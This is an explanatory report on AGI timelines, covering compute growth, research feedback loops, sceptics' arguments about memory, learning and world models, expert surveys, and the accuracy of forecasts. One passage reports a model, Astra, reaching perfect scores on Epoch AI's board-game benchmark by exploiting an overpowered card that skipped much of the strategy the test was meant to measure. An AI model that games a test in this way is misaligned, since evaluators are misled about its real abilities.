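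If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would push the forecast dates back by about 18 months at METR's latest rate, but it wouldn't refute the forecasts. A growing gap would be stronger evidence against them, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company don't establish a trend, and Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic. But horizons on real work matter more to employers than horizons on benchmarks, so a few more reports like OpenAI's could settle much of this dispute.

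### Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

AI companies pay for computing power from sales and investors who expect more sales. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. That growth may not last. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

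Spending cannot triple every year for long. If the industry spent $500 billion this year and tripled that each year, it would spend $13.5 trillion three years later, more than a third of current US economic output. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow.

The argument from trends is therefore strongest for the next few years. If AGI has not arrived by the time spending slows, more of the progress will have to come from better methods. AI could help find them, but testing them also takes computing power.

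### Whether automated research feeds back fast enough

If half of a researcher's work is writing code and the other half is waiting for experiments and interpreting them, AI that wrote all the code instantly would let the researcher finish projects only twice as fast. To do better, AI would have to speed up the other half too, perhaps by choosing fewer and better experiments, as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*. Cotra's formula allows larger speedups because it assumes that extra work can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Even so, a hundredfold increase in work would speed up discovery only tenfold.

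The other question is whether AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose that one doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and that each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets AI do three times as much research per month, the next two take 8 months and about 5 months, and ability explodes within three years. If each doubling lets AI do only 1.5 times as much, the next two take 16 and 21 months, and progress gradually slows.

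Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One year of faster progress also fits both cases, since a single large improvement in coding tools could speed up research once without starting a lasting feedback loop.

An AI that surpassed humans at AI research would still not be AGI by the common definition if it couldn't run a shop or teach a child fractions. Forecasters who expect AGI soon after such a system assume it would quickly work out how to add the missing abilities. That seems likely for abilities that a computer can test in seconds. It is less certain for skills that take months of dealing with people to practise and assess, because faster thinking doesn't shorten that time.

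## The case that current AI lacks something essential

People who expect AGI soon assume that AI will gain its missing abilities as companies add computing power and improve their methods. Sceptics think at least one of those abilities requires something today's language models don't have, though they disagree about what it is. Their candidates include a lasting memory, learning from experience, knowledge of the physical world and a reliable grasp of abstract rules.

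People often conflate three claims: that today's systems are not AGI, that developing current methods further will not produce it, and that it is decades away. Each needs its own evidence, because the first could be true even if the other two are false.

### Lasting memory

During training, a language model stores what it learns in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. chrhenning points out in *Continual Learning* that today's models can't update their own weights, so they learn nothing permanent from a conversation. The user's words go into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. When the window fills up or the conversation ends, the model loses them unless other software saves them.

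Hendrycks and colleagues test for lasting memory with tasks that an attentive coworker would find easy. The system has to name someone it met yesterday, summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or format a balance sheet by a standard the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 in this domain in 2025. The researchers call the lack of memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI.

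They argue that long context windows and search tools hide this weakness, and call both "capability contortions". A long context window is like a diary that a person with amnesia rereads every morning. After 40 working days, an assistant that takes in 50,000 words a day would have to reread 2 million words before it could start. A standard language model compares every word with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Too much text can also overload the model's attention, so it misses what matters.

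Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a search tool hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that grows over time. Searching also works only if the model knows what to look for. An employee who has dealt with an unreliable supplier will hesitate before placing another order, but a model might never think to search for past complaints.

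The usual reply is that a machine doesn't need to remember the way people do. People use diaries and filing cabinets too, and a computer can search its files much faster. OpenAI has built this kind of memory into Codex, its coding tool. In long sessions, models in Codex used to summarise their work to save space, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for details missing from its notes. A system like this could probably answer many of the storage questions that GPT-5 failed.

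Remembering involves updating facts as well as finding them. If a client asks in March for weekly reports and in June for monthly ones, a good assistant replaces the old instruction instead of keeping both. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that AI systems can retrieve and edit information but don't reliably revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. Much of the research they review is on older models, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

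Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that no system was likely to reach an AGI Score of 100% within a year. Nobody published such a score in that time, but nobody has published a score for any 2026 model, so the prediction has not been properly tested.

### Learning from experience

Notes can store facts, but they may not be able to store skills. Someone who has only read a good book about chess openings plays worse than someone who has also played a thousand games.

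Richard Sutton thinks that learning should never stop. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from October 2026, he says that nobody used to need the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual". He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is only an approximation that it must keep correcting. For the same reason, they think it is a mistake to train AI on synthetic (computer-generated) data.

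Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Nobody knows how to measure such a fraction, so the figure is best read as a rough statement of how much he thinks is missing.

An obvious solution is to let a model keep adjusting its weights, but new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. They have not yet shown that this is possible.

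Epoch AI tests whether existing models learn from experience by having an agent repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. The agent can take notes and can score up to 21 objectives each game, but only its last few games count. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* that leading models did not improve even over 30 games. They also lost cards too quickly, which left them less time to complete objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for expert play and 3.5 for random play.

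Epoch AI also gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that good notes were not enough. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was the advice in the first guide.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a newer measure of learning, which compares an agent that plays eight practice games before its two scored games with one that plays only the two scored games. In July, practice made no clear difference or even lowered the score, but by October it added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and two or three to the scores of other leading models.

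Astra improved even more. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one researcher's reports, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full value. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used it too, so exploiting it was a fair way to win, but doing so shows less about general learning than playing well without it would.

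The July result therefore turned out, within three months, not to be a lasting limit. Sutton could reply that only the notes had improved, since the models' weights stayed the same. An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. When Epoch AI let models play 18 games instead of 10, the extra games made little difference, whereas people can need dozens to master the game. But Epoch AI stopped those longer runs in September, before Opus 5.5's result. Nobody has shown whether the newest models would keep improving over months of practice, which is the kind of learning that matters most to Sutton's argument.

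### The data needed for training

Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, sees inefficiency as another sign that something is missing. He told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet, or use vast amounts of computing power for the simplest query. It would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better.

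A child who hears 30,000 words a day would have heard about 110 million by the age of ten. Training a model on 10 trillion words would give it about 90,000 times as many.

A defender of language models can reply that the child has also spent ten years looking at things. If the eyes send the brain a megabyte a second for 12 hours a day, that adds up to about 160 trillion bytes, more than the text of 10 trillion words. But children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be the whole explanation. Evolution may explain some of the rest, since a baby's brain already has some structure at birth.

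Bach's argument applies better to training than to what a model does afterwards. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that Astra needed about half as many actions as people to solve levels of games it had never seen. A model can therefore need far more data than a person to become capable, but then learn some new tasks from less experience.

It still uses much more energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one attempt at a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. (The $340 is what a customer pays, so it covers more than electricity.)

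Whether any of this counts against AGI depends on the definition. The common definition doesn't depend on how much a system had to read first, while Chollet's rates a system lower if it needed to read more. In describing a compact system that reads little and reasons better than people, Bach also predicts that such a system is possible. That prediction remains untested because nobody has built one with the range of a leading language model.

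### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks the next breakthrough will come from AI that understands the physical world. He left Meta to work on this at a start-up, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun gave a more detailed version of the argument in Seoul in October, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Korea Herald story. He argues that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most real-world events are much harder to predict. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could.

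His solution is a *world model*, a system that predicts the results of possible actions so that it can choose between them. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that it should learn a compact description of the scene and predict how that description will change, rather than try to predict every pixel. A robot about to push a cup needs to predict whether the cup will fall, not how every reflection on it will change. But the researchers reject the idea that any single design will be best for everything.

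They also argue that the errors of language models grow with the length of the answer. If each word has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* words contains no errors is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model makes one error per thousand words on average, a 1,000-word answer has about a 37% chance of being error-free, and a 10,000-word answer has about one chance in 22,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a mistake ruins an answer only if the model can't go back and fix it.

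Current models can often fix their mistakes, especially when a computer checks the work. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, puts the length of the proof at 250,000 pages. At 300 words a page, even a model that made only one error per 100 million words would have had about a 50% chance of success if it couldn't correct its errors. But the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the model could find its errors and try again. The prediction that errors must ruin long work has failed for work that a computer can check, though it may still hold where nobody notices a mistake until much later.

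LeCun's prediction about the physical world has held up better. There are still no Level 5 cars, and driverless taxis serve only certain areas. The comparison with a teenager is a little unfair, because a teenager has spent more than 15 years learning how objects move before the first driving lesson. But LeCun wants to give machines that background knowledge.

LeCun's newest evidence is a study he published with Randall Balestriero on 29 October, in which a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Cadot (2026) reports the result in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, a French news article. The result supports Bach as well as LeCun, because it suggests that a system doesn't need to be huge to learn how the world works. But a system can have a good picture of the world without being able to act in it, and the small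 model would have to do what language models do before it could replace them.

Language models can also build models of simple worlds. ARC Prize describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of rules and invented its own notation to track objects and plan moves. In an experiment that let it write programs, it wrote one to navigate a maze, added others to deal with guards and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. These games have fixed rules and few moving parts, so they are closer to the predictable sequences that LeCun already expects language models to handle.

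Robots are a harder test for both sides. General language models lead Playground's robot benchmarks, which counts against the idea that physical skill requires a separate kind of AI, but even the best system is still unreliable at most of the tasks. It is still unclear whether the next breakthrough will come from world models, as LeCun claims, and his claim could become hard to judge if companies build world models into their language models.

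### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus has long argued that language models learn patterns but not the rules behind them. A child who understands addition can add numbers they have never seen, while a system that has only learned what sums usually look like may get most of them right and then fail on an unusual one. Melanie Mitchell objects on similar grounds to reading much into AI's bar exam scores.

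In spring 2026, the evidence seemed to support the view that current AI lacks something essential. ARC Prize describes a game in which Opus 4.7 worked out on the first level that movements were mirrored. On the second level, it discovered that it could also move the mirror line, but then it drifted from the correct rules to imaginary ones about punching holes and needing a flip, and it scored 0.15%.

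By September, Astra had almost overcome that weakness in these games. Its success also complicates Marcus's older argument that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Astra invented and used its own notation, which fits his view that symbols are useful, but it did so without engineers building separate machinery for them.

Mitchell's objection has held up better, because high test scores still don't guarantee good work outside the test. Epoch AI found this when it gave the top-ranked models tasks that its own staff do.

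Marcus now bases his argument more on AI's need for human help and its unreliability. He called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and doubted that current AI could have found the proof alone. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

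Marcus also writes that if AGI had arrived, the project would not have needed a human mathematician. That is too strict a test for most definitions of AGI. Nobody had proved the hypothesis since 1859, so needing help with it doesn't distinguish an AI from a human mathematician, let alone from an ordinary adult. The proof doesn't show that AGI has arrived either, because it is little evidence of how well Claude would do a month of ordinary office work.

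In December, Marcus told a conference in Dubai that AGI will not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. The Turkish news report *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, from Anadolu Ajansı, describes the speech. Unlike Bach's and LeCun's predictions, this one has a date, but a fair test will also require agreement on what counts as AGI.

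### Not yet, not this way, not for decades

Even if these sceptics are all right about what AI lacks in December 2026, that shows only that today's systems are not AGI by the stricter definitions. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage, for example, doesn't show whether better note-taking could fix the problem or an entirely new design would be needed.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances by size into routine engineering, breakthroughs like the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts like the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For memory, a tidier set of notes would be routine engineering. A model that safely updates its weights after every conversation might take a breakthrough, and Sutton's ever-learning agent would probably be a paradigm shift.

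The claim that "more of the same" will not produce AGI also depends on what that phrase covers. If it means only training larger models on more text, the companies have already moved on, since Astra also has searchable notes and practises on tasks. If it includes anything built around a language model, LeCun and Sutton are making a much bolder claim, and the learning gains on Epoch AI's board game are some evidence against it. Sceptics should say in advance which changes would count as a new approach, because otherwise they can credit any success to a new approach and still count every failure against the old one.

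Even a paradigm shift need not take decades. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. LeCun and Sutton both think the field needs a different approach, and both have founded companies to develop one, which suggests they don't expect to wait decades for useful results. Marcus's forecast that AGI will not arrive in 2027 does not rule out 2030.

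AGI could also be decades away even if nothing essential is missing, because current methods might work in principle but need more chips, electricity and money than anyone can supply. To argue for decades, a sceptic needs evidence about how long the missing pieces will take to find or pay for. Several years of serious work on continual learning with little progress would be such evidence. The board game results from July to October suggest a shorter timeline, though three months of progress on one game can't settle how long the rest will take.

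## What expert surveys and forecasters say, and how accurate they have been

The best-known forecasts of AGI come from people who run AI companies. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect estimates from hundreds or thousands of people with less at stake, and their dates are mostly later. In 2023, AI researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. In spring 2026, the median date from a panel of experts was 2050. But most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress since early 2025, so these dates may be too late.

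### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). All had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of these researchers, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both estimates were to cover only what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and to exclude work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

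The table gives the dates by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance. The 2016 figures for respondents and occupations come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues added four venues to the original two for the later survey, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

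Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year. If researchers had based their forecast of when AI could do every task on their forecasts for particular tasks, both should have changed by similar amounts. More likely, the events of 2023 changed their general impression of how fast AI was improving.

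### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047, they can do everything a surgeon does, and there should be almost nothing left to automate by 2116. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys and do not know what causes it. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Somebody who feared a war might give a later date for occupations.
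- Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles.
- "Occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance for three fixed years. The first group gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

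For occupations, respondents who were given fixed years estimated probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers stopped at 2073. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so any date after 2073 for these respondents comes from the shape of the curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices. The figure of 2116 is best read as "most researchers thought this was very far off".

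When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. Three years later, that choice looks odd because AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Who answered

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, even though they were offered $50. People who find AGI exciting or frightening may be more likely to answer, although the invitations described the subject only vaguely. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concern about differences that a list of authors can reveal, such as where people work, but not about differences in what they believe.

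Selection was a bigger problem in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, while only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably think AGI is worth working on.

Even in a broad survey, the result depends on who responds. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. The respondents had published papers on AI, but as far as Grace and colleagues know, they have no unusual skill at forecasting.

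### Newer surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A survey in December 2024 reached more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey. A larger survey from March 2026, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?*, gathered answers from more than 4,000 researchers, but it was meant to study their attitudes rather than to estimate when AGI will arrive.

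The Forecasting Research Institute does ask for dates. It surveys a panel of experts about once a month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks.

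The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

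The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People who quote 2050 often leave out the "if". Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century gives roughly these figures:

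1. The chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%.
2. The chance by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.
3. An even chance overall requires 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5% on the conditional forecast. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057.

This combines medians from different people, so it is approximate. But the experts' forecast was later than the usual summary suggests, though they still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within 13 years.

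This definition is stricter than many. A system that beat nine-tenths of professionals in every office job except one would not meet it. A 2019 survey required only that machines be *collectively* better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a standard that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces. A collection of specialised programs might meet that standard, as it might meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

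### How Metaculus turns AGI into a question

A prediction of AGI can't be marked right or wrong without a definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such predictions, cites the annual *State of AI Report*. In October, the report ended its forecasts for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. The report rated two of its previous ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Whoever grades the AGI prediction in 2027 will first have to decide what it meant.

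Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines AGI in advance by listing what a system has to do. Users spread their probability over possible dates, and the site combines their forecasts into a median. The question closes when a system meets every condition, and that date becomes the answer.

The site has two well-known questions about AGI. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the easier one and requires a single system to meet four conditions.

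| Condition for weak AGI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | Arguably met: GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Almost certainly within reach: GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one set in 2023 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The score is easy for current models, but outsiders can't check the training data |
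| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Probably the hardest to show, though leading models learn simpler new games quickly |

A Winograd schema tests common sense with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know that "it" means the trophy.

"A single system" means one that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT question or describe what it is doing in the game. This excludes a set of programs each built for one of the tests.

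The harder question requires these abilities:

| Condition for strong AGI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | Not shown by GPT-4.5's five-minute test |
| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | The average is met, but the minimum is doubtful |
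| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach |
| Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Not met: robots are still unreliable at simpler tasks |

The MMLU minimum is doubtful because the exam is flawed. Gema and colleagues checked a sample of its virology questions in 2024 and found errors in 57% of them. A model that knew virology perfectly might score below 75% because the answer key is sometimes wrong.

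In October 2025, forecasters' median date for weak AGI was 17 October 2027. In March 2026, the median date for strong AGI was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Both forecasts predate the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they don't reflect the debate that followed.

The median forecast date for weak AGI moved later even though AI was improving quickly. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that the median was once 18 October 2025. It was 2026 in February 2025 and 7 February 2027 in June, and by October it had moved another eight months later.

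The conditions probably explain this better than any loss of confidence in AI. One user of Manifold, a prediction market, bet against weak AGI arriving in 2025 because the conditions included *Montezuma's Revenge* and required a single system. An AI company gains little by exploring a 1984 Atari game under the required conditions, so the date depends partly on when someone tries.

Manifold replaced the list of conditions with agreement among industry experts, and one user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Precise conditions avoid that problem, but they can be a poor measure of what people wanted to know. For example, a system could meet all four conditions for weak AGI but be unable to manage a project for a month.

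### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
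|---|---|---|
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
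| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030. The typical forecaster was less optimistic and missed by even more. One cause of the errors was assuming that scores rise by a fixed number of points each year. A score that doubles every year goes from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points a year falls further behind each year.

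The revenue forecast was much closer. "Annualised" revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and it can stall, as OpenAI's did that autumn. Todd's own median forecast for all the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high.

An older forecasting tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), but it happened in July 2025.

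One way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and a lower score is better. The superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in every 43 times, so this miss alone would prove little.

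The panel has since raised its expectations, but not always by enough. In spring 2026, its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model while the survey was still open.

Choosing different forecasts can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad medal came true. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions get attention because they are extreme, so a list of them will contain many that were too early. Todd's list consists mostly of numerical forecasts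 from panels, which is fairer to ordinary forecasters, but Todd also chose which forecasts to include and graded some of his own answers.

### What this record shows about AGI dates

Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath may still be right about AGI, because AGI depends on the abilities that arrive last. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 17 years to install the wiring in a new house. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in three years, but robots are still slow at much easier jobs than wiring a house. The large error in the mathematics forecast is therefore very weak evidence that the wiring forecast is also too late.

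Revenue is also only an indirect measure of ability. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now. If AGI is defined as AI that can do most paid work, those effects are closer to the definition than mathematics scores are, although they may appear some time after AI gains the ability.

The misses also aren't independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether that would last. Todd often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did this would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, as well as revenue, so ten wrong forecasts might reflect one wrong assumption.

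Still, the record should move AGI dates somewhat earlier. Suppose an expert in 2026 expected AGI in 2050, but AI is improving twice as fast as that expert assumed. If everything AGI needs is improving at that rate, the remaining 24 years become 12 and the date becomes 2038. If half of the 24 years was for something that is improving only as fast as the expert assumed, such as learning reliably over months, the wait is 12 + 6 = 18 years and the date is 2044. The size of the correction depends on what is holding AGI back, and FrontierMath scores don't measure that.

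Forecasts can err in either direction. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but overall progress on its numerical predictions has been about three-quarters as fast as it described. Skill at ordinary forecasting also may not carry over to AGI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. Superforecasters build their records on questions that are settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like AGI because none have happened yet.

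### Herding

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years, though it judged none of them especially reliable. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, but the groups overlap. For example, Metaculus users can see the current median before they forecast, and Todd is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

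In November 2026, many people changed their AI timelines within days of one another. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress. Lifland and colleagues moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year.

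The forecasters' agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, all of the forecasters' new dates are too early. Changing their minds together doesn't necessarily mean they copied one another, since good new evidence should affect everyone.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people reacted too strongly to the METR report. Tadepalli had written an explanation of the report and largely agreed with its findings, but objects that it covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take much longer usually think the delay will come after that, when AI has to learn skills for which companies can't easily collect data. The report has no evidence about that step, so it isn't a reason for them to change their dates.
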